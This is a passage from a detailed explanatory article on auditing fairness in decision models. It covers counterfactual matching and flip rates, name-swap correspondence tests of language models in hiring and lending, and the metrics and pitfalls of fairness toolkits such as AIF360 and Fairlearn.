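where n is the number of people in the disadvantaged group. The symbols have the opposite meanings to those in FlipTest. F⁺ counts the people who were refused while their neighbours in the other group were approved, and F⁻ counts the reverse. The metric runs from −1 to 1, and is near zero if the flips in the two directions balance.

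With this small change in the matching, the invented lender passes. Each refused applicant in B has at least 20 neighbours in A with the same income and postcode, all of whom were also refused. The 30 high-income southerners in B can be matched with the same 20 in A, so nobody has to be matched with a northerner. With one neighbour per person, FT is 0, although FlipTest finds 20 flips. If the auditor leaves postcode out of the distance and breaks ties at random, about 36 refused applicants in B get an approved neighbour and about 16 approved applicants get a refused one. FT is then about 0.2, which is the gap in approval rates.

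In a small dataset, a person's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to them. *ComplAI* (De, Panchanan and colleagues, 2022) adds synthetic people, made by combining the features of real ones, so that everyone has a closer match, and argues that this makes the test more reliable. But it generates each synthetic person by looking for a small change that reverses the model's decision, which concentrates the new people near the decision boundary. Flips are more likely there, so adding these people could distort the flip rate.

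*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2025) matches people on financial features such as income and debt, leaving out likely proxies such as postcode. Both people must also have the same true outcome, so a good borrower is compared only with another good borrower. The flip rate is the share of people whose predicted decision differs from their match's. In the lender example, if area determines repayment, the method matches southerners only with southerners and finds no flips, but if income determines repayment, it can match a refused southerner with an approved northerner. The lender can't tell from its records which is true, because it never lent in the south.

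Popoola and Sheppard also compared how much each input contributed to matched people's scores. On German credit data, three standard methods for making models fairer left about 90% of people with the same decision as their match but a different pattern of contributions. Popoola and Sheppard call this hidden bias, but a fair model could also produce different patterns, because matched people still differ in many inputs.

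A low flip rate can also be misleading. When Popoola and Sheppard trained a model to use similar reasoning for matched people, its error rates became equal across groups, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.8235. About 70% of the borrowers in that dataset have good credit, so a model that approved everyone would get the same results and have no flips.

### When the model's inputs leave out the attribute

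All these methods require data on who belongs to which group. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection* (Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues, 2023) uses predicted group membership instead. In its example, a bank's model refuses Anna a loan without using her sex as an input. The auditor makes small changes to her record, such as a higher income or a longer employment contract, until the model approves it. A separate classifier then predicts sex from each approved version. If it predicts female for Anna's original record and male for the approved versions, the bank's model may be favouring characteristics associated with men.

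The counterfactual flip rate is the share of a refused person's approved versions that the classifier assigns to the other group. Cornacchia and colleagues generated 100 versions of each refused person. On Adult census data, seven ordinary models that did not receive sex as an input had flip rates 67 to 74 percentage points higher for women than for men.

The gap depends on how the auditor produces the new versions. For a model trained to hide information about sex, the gap was 8 points when an algorithm invented the records and 54 points when the auditor chose them from real people. The sex classifier also has to be accurate. On German credit data, the classifiers were right for 69% to 73% of people in the test set, while always guessing "male" would be right for about 69% of people in the full dataset. Someone must also have recorded the sex of enough people to train the classifier.

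A weak proxy can produce the highest possible score. The invented lender would approve any refused applicant who moved north. A classifier that predicts group from postcode would assign every southerner to B and every northerner to A, but it would be right only 60% of the time. It would assign the approved version of every refused applicant to A, whichever group the applicant was in. The flip rates would therefore be 100% for B and 0% for A.

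### Poor matches

A mapping that must reproduce the other group's distribution will match dissimilar people if the groups are very different. This happened when Black and colleagues restricted the Chicago audit to people with high original risk scores. That left more than 5,000 black people but fewer than 700 white people, nearly all of them young. The network therefore matched some older black people with much younger white people. Because the classifier treats youth as a sign of risk, 102 black people marked as low-risk had high-risk counterparts, while 216 marked as high-risk had low-risk ones.

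The first map suggested that the classifier was harsher on black people, but matching in the other direction suggested that it was harsher on white people. In the second matching, 190 white people were marked as high-risk while their black counterparts were marked as low-risk, and there were no cases of the reverse. Black and colleagues attributed the contradiction to the small number of white people available for training.

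Popoola and Sheppard let the auditor set a maximum distance and leave people unmatched if nobody in the other group is within it. This avoids bad comparisons, but it excludes people whose circumstances differ most from those of the other group, such as residents of a highly segregated area.

The cost function can also make a match look better than it is. In the law school experiment, Black and colleagues used the original units, so one point on the admission test counted as much as one grade point. As a result, test scores influenced the matching far more than grades did. Standardizing the features would avoid this, but would assume that one standard deviation matters equally for every feature. FlipTest works with any cost function and does not specify who should choose it.

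Categories are harder still, because there is no natural distance between a nurse and an electrician. Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2025), in *Optimal Transport on Categorical Data for Counterfactuals using Compositional Data*, replace each category with a list of probabilities predicted from the person's other features, and then match those lists. This avoids inventing an order for the categories, but the probabilities depend on the prediction model. For one borrower in their German credit data who wanted a car loan, the simplest model gave a 41% probability that the loan was for a car and 42% that it was for equipment. Converting those probabilities back to the most likely category would change the loan's purpose before any matching.

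Matching on many features at once also makes it hard to explain why two people are counterparts. *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (2024) describes a way to match one feature at a time. A woman might first get the income of a man at the same percentile, then the savings of a man at the same percentile among men with that income. Each step is easy to explain, but the order of the steps comes from a causal graph, which the auditor again has to defend.

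## Swapping names and other signals in tests of language models

Matching people across groups works on data in columns, but résumés are written in prose, so auditors of models that process text usually write the matching examples themselves. They use the correspondence audit, an experiment that economists developed to test employers. The researcher sends out fictitious applications that are equally good but differ in a signal such as the applicant's name, and compares the responses.

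In the classic example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Applicants with distinctively white names got callbacks about 9.7% of the time, 50% more often than those with distinctively black names, who got them about 6.5% of the time (Gao, Jiang and Yan, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026). A later study by Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American firms and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points. Because the researchers assign the names, differences in qualifications can't explain such gaps.

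### The same résumé under two names

A language model processes each request separately, so an auditor can send it applications that are identical except for the name. An employer would notice the duplicates. The auditor writes a base application, makes copies with different names, and submits each copy several times. The auditor then compares average scores between the groups the names suggest, and decisions within each set of copies.

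Gao and colleagues gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs and asked for a "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, said yes only to the white name in 953 pairs and only to the black name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.1 points. As with FlipTest's two flipsets, the gap depends only on the pairs that got different decisions. McNemar's test checks whether those pairs split evenly. If b and c are the numbers in each direction, the statistic is

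(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c),

which is about 186 here, while anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine significantly favoured black names, by up to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, though they tested only one model from the older generation.

The largest gap, in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, came from 3,643 pairs with different decisions, 15% of the total. About 2,180 favoured the black name and 1,460 the white one. It is tempting to conclude that a different name would have changed the result for 15% of applicants, but some of those decisions might have changed on a second run with the same name. If a model approves an applicant with probability q whatever the name, two runs disagree with probability

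2q(1 − q).

Two independent runs of the same application give different decisions 50% of the time for a borderline applicant with q = 0.5, and 18% of the time with q = 0.9. These random changes cancel out in the gap between groups, but they add to the flip rate. A flip rate therefore means little until the auditor has also rerun the applications with their names unchanged.

In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) asked two older models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, for career advice on behalf of users who stated their age, sex and whether they were immigrants. GPT-4 used more cautious words such as "might" with younger men. But the researchers collected only one answer for each prompt and identity, so they could not measure how much the wording varies when the identity stays the same.

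### Nearly a million summaries

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, did rerun the same names. They studied an earlier step in hiring, in which one model summarises a résumé and a person or another model judges the summary. They built 5,118 synthetic résumés from anonymised career histories and official descriptions of job tasks, and paired each with three real job advertisements. Every résumé came in eight versions, with names that signalled a white, black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman. Four models summarised each version twice, which gives

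5,118 × 3 × 8 × 4 × 2 = 982,656 summaries.

The models were GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B, all from 2024. Each had to write three factual sentences and a fourth on how well the applicant suited the job, without using the name or a gendered pronoun. The models nearly always complied, so word choice was almost the only way a name could influence a later judge.

On average, changing the name hardly affected the summaries. They differed between groups by less than one word in length and by about 0.01 in sentiment, on a scale from −1 to 1. The larger differences were in a few extreme cases, mostly in the fourth sentence. Nghiem and colleagues used a classifier to score that sentence for agency, meaning how far it presents someone as taking the initiative. For one applicant to a chief executive's job, Llama wrote of "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name,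 which scored 0.08, and of "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability" under a black man's name, which scored 0.90. A recruiter might well treat those phrases as equivalent, so the classifier probably exaggerates some of the differences.

To see whether the wording affected decisions, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini and Gemma rate applicants' fit for the job from 1 to 10, with at least a 6 needed to pass. Each model rated 5,000 sets of eight versions, given the résumé, only the fourth sentence of Gemma's summary, or the whole summary. The flip rate is the share of the 28 pairs of versions in a set that get different decisions. If k versions pass, the flip rate is k(8 − k)/28, so a single failure gives 7/28, or 25%. The table shows the average flip rate over all sets.

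| What the judge saw | Flip rate, GPT-4o-mini | Flip rate, Gemma | Sets with scores 2 or more points apart, GPT-4o-mini | Same, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Fourth sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.0% | 20.6% |
| Whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% | 5.9% | 8.3% |

When the judges saw only the fourth sentence, GPT-4o-mini's fit scores did not differ significantly between the eight groups. Gemma's did, but group accounted for about 0.02% of the variation. A comparison of groups would have detected almost no difference, but the flip rates were well above those for the résumé.

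Nghiem and colleagues conclude that the evaluative sentence replaced a bias in one direction with instability in both. Judges given the résumés tended to favour black and Hispanic women over white men, but the effect was small, with group explaining only about 0.1% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's fit scores. The rise in flips largely disappeared when the judges were given the whole summary, as a real judge usually would be. It persisted for the tenth of applicants whose fourth sentences varied most in agency. GPT-4o-mini's scores were at least 2 points apart for 15.2% of these applicants when it was given the whole summary, compared with 7.2% when it was given their résumés.

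### Separating the name from the noise

To control for noise, Nghiem and colleagues compared the two runs for each name and set a threshold at the difference in agency that only 5% of reruns exceeded. If names had no effect, about 5% of name swaps should exceed it too. For the pair of groups with the highest rate, nearly 10% of swaps exceeded it with Gemma, 9% with Llama and 7.5% with Qwen, but only 5.3% with GPT-4o-mini. Changes above this threshold were about equally common in each direction.

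Some name swaps produced an extreme change in agency or subjectivity. Depending on the model and the measure, 72% to 88% of the sets where this happened also contained an extreme change between two runs with the same name, compared with only about a fifth of all sets. So most of the extreme changes after a name swap occurred for applicants whose summaries were unstable even when the name stayed the same.

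The control has three weaknesses. First, this last comparison sets the largest of 28 differences between names against the largest of only 8 differences between reruns, and the largest of a bigger set tends to be larger. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) made a similar mistake in an early draft of *AgentFairBench*, a test of models that make decisions about people. They compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two runs and took the resulting ratio of about 2.4 for a substantial disparity. They then proved that normally distributed noise alone would give an expected ratio of 2.25. With eight groups it would be about 2.5.

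Rerunning an identical prompt may also be too weak a test. The models were set to choose the most likely word each time, and in 77% of Gemma's reruns the agency score didn't change at all. Any change to the input, including a new name, can change a close choice between two words, whether or not it signals race. Nghiem and colleagues reply that swaps within a race produced fewer extreme changes than swaps between races. But they gave everyone in a racial group the same surname, such as Washington for every black applicant, so a swap within a race changed only the first name, while a swap between races changed both. Swapping two full names from the same group would be a better control.

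Finally, the control covers the wording of the summaries but not the judges' decisions. Nobody reran the judges on a second summary with the same name, so the flip rates of 8.8% and 10.2% include an unknown amount of noise.

### Discrimination or arbitrariness

Nghiem and colleagues argue that the summaries violate counterfactual fairness because changing only the name changes the score. But Kusner and colleagues' criterion also requires changing whatever race affects, and a name swap leaves the rest of the résumé the same. For this reason, Morla and colleagues make no such claim for their own swaps. The criterion also compares probabilities, so an applicant with a 50% chance of approval under either name can get different decisions without any violation.

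That applicant still has a good complaint, because a qualified person can be rejected effectively at random. Nghiem and colleagues cite Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's argument that arbitrary exclusion can be wrong when it is systematic, even if it doesn't favour any group. But the applicant was not rejected because of race, and a different name would not have improved their chances.

Giving the same applicant a 60% chance under one name and 50% under another would be discrimination, even if other applicants had the opposite pattern and the groups came out equal. To distinguish a 10-point difference for a single applicant from random variation with 80% power, an auditor needs about 390 runs under each name, and Nghiem and colleagues had two. Their best candidates for discrimination are the 12% to 28% of sets with an extreme name effect but no extreme change between reruns, though most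 of their evidence suggests arbitrariness.

They suggest a cheap safeguard of running every résumé twice under the applicant's own name and sending unstable cases to a person. They expect this to catch about three quarters of the high-risk cases without anyone recording race. It would probably catch fewer, since their figure counts a case as unstable if the result changed a lot on a rerun under any of eight names, and a real applicant has only one name.

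### Tests of newer models

The most careful test of 2026 models found little effect of names. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about jobs, loans and emergency patients to Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates. An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them but penalised some of them when ranking. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons in advance to see whether this happened elsewhere, and none was significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. In hiring, the models rated applications with black names 0.05 points higher than those with white names, with a confidence interval from just above zero to 0.09.

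When all four candidates had otherwise identical applications, the models always ranked them equal, whether they differed in race or only in a hobby. Asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. Because the candidates always tied, this comparison couldn't reveal a preference. The researchers mixed applications of different quality and rotated the names among them, so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality. Only 2% of the models' descriptions of these requests mentioned fairness or bias. In these rankings, being listed first improved a candidate's position by 0.11 places, about twice the largest effect of a name, though the estimates were too imprecise to establish that the two effects differed.

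Vohra and Ravikiran checked the power of their test by adding artificial disparities to their rankings. They recovered disparities of a quarter of a place or more but could not reliably detect the smallest ones. They collected extra data for hiring and ruled out a penalty as large as the 0.067 places in the charity study, but they could not rule out a penalty that large for loans or patients.

In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) tested still newer models in November. They compared two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, with two decision models, JEV and Laya, which assign probabilities to a fixed list of answers without writing any text. Each model scored 572 real CVs for 11 jobs. The researchers then added one line to the top of a CV, either an explicit signal, such as "Ethnicity: Asian", or an implicit one, a name. They also had the unchanged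 CVs scored seven times to measure how much the scores varied between runs.

| Model | Shortlist places that changed on a rerun | Shortlisted candidates who dropped out after the added line |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 2.9% | 0% to 8.2% |
| Laya | 0% | 11.8% to 23.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29.6% | 24.5% to 50.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.3% | 3.7% to 14.8% |

The shortlist was the top five for each job, and the ranges cover different signals of sex, ethnicity and origin. For the two GPT models, no signal had a significant effect on average scores or ranks. JEV showed several significant effects, but the largest was 0.37 points out of 100. It scored candidates with Black names 0.24 points higher than those with white names, and candidates with Asian names 0.11 points lower. Stating that a candidate was Asian made almost no difference. The effects in GPT-6 Luna were about the same size, but its scores varied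 eight times as much between runs, so the test could not distinguish them from noise. Finding bias in JEV but not in Luna therefore reflects how stable their scores are more than which model is fairer.

The table's two columns are also not quite comparable. A rerun rescored every candidate, while the test of signals rescored one candidate at a time and kept the other scores fixed. Reruns had more ways to change the shortlist, so a signal could have a real effect and still cause fewer changes than a rerun.

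Laya shows why rerunning an identical prompt is not enough. It gave the same output every time, but adding almost any line to a CV, including "Gender: Male", moved the candidate down by a place or two. An auditor who compared CVs marked "Female" only with the originals would wrongly blame that word for the drop. Laya was also little better than chance at telling suitable candidates from unsuitable ones. Name tests don't detect this problem, because a model that ignored the CVs altogether would pass every one.

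### Audits of hiring software

Two papers from August 2026 propose audit methods for firms that screen applicants. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, describe one in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. Language models write base résumés with no personal details, some suited to the job and some not, and then add signals of sex, age, distance from work, languages and disability. The unsuitable résumés let the auditor check whether a signal wrongly improves a candidate's result. In the demonstration, a ranking model scored 100 candidates for each of five jobs, using a neutral version of each résumé and nine other versions.

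Between 1.6% and 3.2% of candidates moved into or out of the top ten, below the tolerance of 5%. But only a tenth of candidates were in the top ten to begin with. In 500 rankings, a flip rate of 3.2% means that 8 people left the top ten and 8 replaced them, so 16% of the 50 candidates originally there lost their places.

The method also ranked each version only against other résumés with the same signals. If the model took ten points from every woman over 50 with a disability, their order would stay the same and the flip rate would be zero. The penalty would show only in the average scores, which rose slightly for all nine versions in this demonstration. Most versions changed several characteristics at once, so the auditor could not have told which one caused a difference.

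The other audit, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, replaces the values of a candidate's suspected proxies with those of a favoured group. It flags decisions that change and measures how far each score shifts. The test used a simple classifier trained on Adult census data, with high income standing in for being hired. The audit flagged 8.0% of decisions, including 0.9% that changed from rejection to acceptance. Reviewing the 5% of cases with the largest score shifts would have found 55% of these harmed candidates, compared with 6% if reviewers had picked members of disadvantaged groups.

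The classifier received sex, race and an over-40 marker as inputs, and the audit neutralised those inputs, so the experiment was close to an ordinary attribute flip. Reversing every flagged decision raised women's selection rate from 8% to 45% of men's. That was still far below the four-fifths threshold, because education and working hours also carried information about sex. With a real résumé, the auditor would first have to find the proxies in the text.

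### What else a name signals

A name also suggests a person's class, age and nationality. Morla and colleagues asked models what they inferred from the names used in the test. The models identified the intended race almost perfectly, but their guesses about social class followed race closely. In some of the hiring tests in *AgentFairBench*, names that suggested a white man got slightly lower scores than the others. This difference is a response to everything the names suggest, and using more names from the same lists would not separate race from class.

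Different signals of the same group can give different results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which the size and even the direction of the apparent bias depended on the signal. One reason is that models don't recognise all signals equally well. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that some cues meant to suggest a user was black led models to infer this much more often than others. Prompts without a cue don't provide a neutral baseline. Given no cue, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 assumed that nearly every user was white, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown".

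A name swap also misses any discrimination that depends on the rest of the text. Models can infer applicants' demographic identity from the prose of résumés with the names removed, and earlier research found racist decisions based on dialect alone, as the pain management audit notes. If a model penalises the way an applicant writes, it penalises both versions of the résumé, whichever name is at the top.

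Constructed résumés contain few such clues, so Nghiem and colleagues suggest that their results understate the bias in real hiring. That may be right, but real résumés also give a model more evidence of ability, which could reduce the name's effect. In their data, longer résumés generally had fewer extreme name effects, but those listing more jobs had more of them.

The instructions and the setting also affect the results. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cites hiring tests in which the effect of a name varied with the wording of the prompt, although Vohra and Ravikiran found no such variation with two rewordings. Morla and colleagues cite a study by Karvonen and Marks in which telling a model to avoid bias removed the disparities in a simple hiring test but stopped working once the researchers added realistic details. A firm's system could therefore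 pass an audit that used short prompts without such details and still discriminate against real applicants.

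## Measuring many criteria at once: fairness toolkits

Name swaps, matching, flips and group rates each detect one kind of unfairness, so an auditor who runs only one test will miss the others. Pluralists conclude that auditors should compute several criteria and explain why the results differ. In *AI Fairness 360*, Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) cite a count of at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness and argue that no single metric suits every context. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) adds that reducing the list to a consistent set would narrow the range of values an audit can reflect.

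A fairness toolkit is software that does these calculations. The user supplies decisions and group membership, and the toolkit returns anything from a few numbers to several dozen.

### The main toolkits

IBM released AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) in 2018 with 71 metrics and nine algorithms for reducing bias. To audit a classifier, the user supplies one dataset with the true outcomes and another with the model's decisions, and specifies which groups are "privileged" and "unprivileged". Fairlearn began at Microsoft Research, and a volunteer community now maintains it. Fairlearn takes the outcomes, the decisions and one or more columns of group membership, and returns any chosen metric for each group, along with the largest gap between groups.

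The Aequitas bias-audit toolkit, which is unrelated to the test generator AEQUITAS, compares each group with a reference group. Users can upload data to its website. It also has a "fairness tree", a series of questions that helps them choose a metric. Google's What-If Tool is a visual interface where users can edit a person's record and see whether the prediction changes, or move the decision threshold for each group.

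Wong, Madaio and Merrill note in *Seeing Like a Toolkit* that Amazon's SageMaker Clarify is proprietary code for customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud service. LangFair, an open-source package from the American health company CVS Health, tests language models on the user's own prompts. It changes words in the prompts that signal sex or race and compares the responses. It also measures toxic language and stereotypes.

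| Toolkit | Group metrics | Subgroups | Individual measures | Attribute flips | Causal counterfactuals | Confidence intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIF360 | Yes | Yes, including a search | Consistency, generalized entropy | No | No | No |
| Fairlearn | Yes | Intersections of chosen attributes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Aequitas | Yes | Only those the user defines | No | No | No | Significance tests instead |
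| What-If Tool | Yes | One or two features at a time | Most similar person with the opposite decision | By hand | No | No |
| Clarify | Yes | Within categories the user names | Generalized entropy, flip test on neighbours | No | No | No |
| LangFair | For classification tasks | No | No | In prompts | No | No |

"No" means the toolkit has no ready-made function. A programmer could add a bootstrap or an attribute flip to any of the open-source packages in a few lines of code.

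AIF360's subgroup search covers groups defined by linear threshold rules, the class that Kearns and colleagues studied. The latest version of AIF360 also includes FACTS (Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups), which compares how hard it is for members of different groups to reverse a refusal, for example by earning more. FACTS doesn't estimate what a person's record would have been if they had belonged to another group, so it isn't a test of counterfactual fairness.

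IBM offers a separate package for individual fairness called inFairness. Unlike AIF360, it includes EXPLORE, a method for learning a fair metric, and an auditor based on SenSR.

The toolkits are not equally well maintained. Fairlearn released version 0.14.0 on 7 June 2026, according to piwheels' *fairlearn* page, and Fairlearn's *Installation and version guide* already has an entry for 0.15.0. In October 2026, the latest version of AIF360 on PyPI, the main index of Python packages, was still 0.6.1, from April 2024. A neglected package can stop working when the software it relies on changes. Version 0.6.1 included a fix for this kind of problem, according to AIF360's release notes, because AIF360 had been using a feature that the numerical library NumPy had removed. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025) examined 50 fairness projects on GitHub and also found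 uneven maintenance.

### Consistency and generalized entropy

The consistency score described earlier compares a person with each neighbour separately. AIF360's version compares each person's result ŷᵢ with the average for their k nearest neighbours:

1 − (1/n) Σᵢ |ŷᵢ − (1/k) Σⱼ ŷⱼ|,

where the inner sum runs over the neighbours and k is 5 unless the user changes it. If an applicant is approved and two of her five neighbours are refused, the neighbours' average is 0.6, and she contributes 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 to the score.

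The two versions agree for yes-or-no decisions but can differ for model scores. Suppose an applicant scores 0.5, two of her neighbours score 0.1 and two score 0.9. Her score differs from each of theirs by 0.4 but equals their average, so her consistency is perfect. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (Zhao and Ng, 2026) shows that if every pair of people within a distance τ of each other satisfies Dwork and colleagues' condition with constant L, nobody's score can differ from their neighbourhood's average by more than Lτ. The paper also shows that the converse is false, so a small difference from the average doesn't guarantee that the pairs satisfy the condition.

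The score also averages over people, so a consistency of 0.98 among 1,000 applicants could mean that 20 people got the opposite decision from all their neighbours. It still compares an applicant who has an unusual record with her five nearest neighbours, however little they resemble her.

The source code of an earlier version of AIF360 measures distance on every feature in the dataset, so income in dollars far outweighs a postcode coded as 0 or 1 unless the user rescales it. The code also counts each person as one of their own five neighbours, unless other people have identical records. Someone whose four other neighbours all got the opposite decision therefore scores 0.2 instead of 0.

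An auditor can make a more serious mistake because the function scores whichever labels it is given. The class for auditing classifiers inherits the function, and that class's main dataset contains the true outcomes. An auditor who calls the function there measures whether similar people had similar outcomes, not whether the model treated them similarly. To test the model, the auditor has to build a dataset with the model's decisions in the label column.

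The generalized entropy index comes from economists' measures of income inequality. AIF360's documentation defines each person's "benefit" as

bᵢ = ŷᵢ − yᵢ + 1,

where yᵢ is the true outcome. A correct decision gives a benefit of 1, an undeserved approval gives 2 and an undeserved refusal gives 0. If μ is the average benefit, the index with its usual setting of α = 2 is

(1/2n) Σᵢ [(bᵢ/μ)² − 1].

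Suppose that income determines repayment. The invented lender then makes 100 correct decisions, wrongly approves 50 low-income northerners and wrongly refuses 50 high-income southerners. The average benefit is 1, so the index is

(50 × 3 − 50 × 1 + 100 × 0) / 400 = 0.25.

The index splits into inequality within groups and inequality between them. The average benefit is 1.1 in group A and 0.9 in group B, so the between-group part is 0.005, or 2% of the total. Reporting only this share would make a 20-point gap in approvals look trivial.

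The index measures how unevenly errors fall on people. It contains no measure of similarity, so it can't test Dwork and colleagues' condition. If area determines repayment, every decision is correct and the index is 0, even though applicants with the same income get opposite decisions. A lender that approved everyone would satisfy the condition under any fair metric, but if half the applicants failed to repay, its index would be about 0.06. *Fair Enough: Searching for Sufficient Measures of Fairness* (2021) found several clusters of individual metrics so insensitive in its experiments that it advised against criticising an analysis for omitting them.

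An auditor can test the condition more closely by calculating, for every pair of people in the sample, the difference in their scores divided by the distance between them. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, do this with Euclidean distance and call a model individually fair if the 99th percentile of these ratios is at most 1. They chose the percentile because it is more stable than the maximum. With 1,000 people, however, nearly 5,000 pairs could violate the condition and the model would still pass.

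### Auditing the lender

An analyst auditing the lender with AIF360 starts with 200 rows giving each applicant's income, postcode, group and decision. The classifier metrics also require true outcomes, and the lender has none for the 100 southerners it refused.

It is safest to use the simpler class of metrics, which needs only one dataset, with the decision as the label. It returns an approval ratio of 0.67, a difference of −0.20 and a consistency score of 1. An analyst who wants error rates might instead drop applicants with unknown outcomes, but that leaves 100 northerners, all approved, and the gaps in approval rates, true positive rates and false positive rates all disappear. Recording the refused applicants as people who would not have repaid is no better, because every recorded good borrower is then someone the lender approved. The true positive rate is therefore 100% in both groups,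 regardless of how many refused applicants would have repaid.

If the analyst somehow knew the outcomes, AIF360 would give these results, with B as the unprivileged group:

| Output | If income determines repayment | If area determines repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Approval ratio, B to A | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Approval difference, B minus A | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Equal opportunity difference | −0.20 | 0 |
| Average odds difference | −0.20 | 0 |
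| Average predictive value difference | 0 | 0 |
| Generalized entropy index | 0.25 | 0 |
| Consistency of decisions | 1 | 1 |

Several of these numbers depend on choices the software leaves to the user. If the analyst names B as the privileged group, the approval ratio becomes 1.5, and a check that flags only ratios below 0.8 will pass the lender. The same thing happens if the analyst codes refusal as the favourable label, which is an easy mistake to make when the model predicts default.

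The decision threshold matters as much. If the lender's model scores northerners 0.64 and southerners 0.56, an audit at a threshold of 0.5 instead of the lender's 0.6 would return a ratio of 1, because both groups score above 0.5. An audit measures the lender's actual decisions only if it uses the lender's threshold.

The user also decides how to divide people into groups, but the records limit the options. Ruggieri, Alvarez and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can We Trust Fair-AI?* that an audit can't detect discrimination against non-binary people if the data codes gender only as male or female. They also warn that differences and ratios can rank disparities differently. The disparity between approval rates of 1% and 2% is smaller than that between 80% and 90% when measured as a difference (one point versus ten), but larger when measured as a ratio (0.5 versus 0.89).

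AIF360's documentation can mislead users about the average odds difference, which is the average of two signed gaps, one in false positive rates and one in true positive rates. According to the documentation, a value of 0 indicates equality of odds, but the value is also 0 when the two gaps cancel out. Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 90% for group A and 70% for group B, and a false positive rate of 10% for A and 30% for B. The gaps are both 0.2 in size but have opposite signs, so their average is 0 even though the model is less accurate for B. AIF360 has another metric that averages the absolute gaps, which gives 0.2 in this case.

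### How practitioners use them

Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, watched practitioners make these choices. The participants had faced fairness problems at work but had never used a toolkit. The eleven who finished each built a model to predict which Portuguese secondary school students needed tutoring, spent about half an hour exploring Fairlearn and AIF360 while thinking aloud, and then tried to apply one of them.

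Nine of the eleven participants treated sex as a sensitive feature, and seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive features. None of the seven considered whether other features might be proxies for the sensitive ones. Most participants copied code straight from the tutorials, and only one tried to work out what the choice of metric or sensitive feature might imply.

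Five of the seven participants who had planned to predict a quantity, such as a grade, switched to predicting a category after seeing that the toolkits supported classification better. For a school allocating tutors, this switch could replace a ranking of students by need with a cut-off that somebody has to choose.

The one-hour interviews involved only eleven first-time users, so they can't show how common these mistakes are among experienced auditors. Deng and colleagues also ran an online survey, which 56 people answered at least in part. It suggests that the time pressure was not just a product of the experiment. Of 24 respondents to one question, 14 said they would look for the fastest solution to a fairness problem. Only 5 of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for dealing with such problems.

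An earlier study by Lee and Singh, from 2021, compared six open-source toolkits and used interviews and a survey to ask practitioners what they wanted from them. According to Thirunahari's slides on *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, the study found that the toolkits integrated poorly with existing tools and were inadequately documented. Ten of Deng and colleagues' eleven participants also said that a toolkit had to fit easily into their existing work. Eight noticed that Fairlearn's commands resemble those of scikit-learn, a standard machine learning library they already knew.

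Research on fairness metrics has the same gaps in coverage as the toolkits. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found that group metrics dominated the literature, studies applied individual metrics inconsistently, and only two studies used counterfactual fairness.

### Choosing the number that passes

With so many metrics available, a firm can report only the ones that make it look good. The lender could truthfully announce perfect consistency and no difference in predictive values, since both hold whether income or area determines repayment. Readers would not learn that group B's approval rate is two-thirds of group A's.

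Defenders of toolkits reply that developers should report more fully. *Embracing Contradiction* recommends that developers document where each metric comes from and how far it conflicts with the others. Bellamy and colleagues say that a comprehensive toolkit lets users make the most appropriate choice, which they should base on knowledge of the subject. This is a good argument for computing many metrics, but it relies on the firm to publish unflattering results. Agreeing on the list of metrics before anyone sees the results would be a stronger safeguard.

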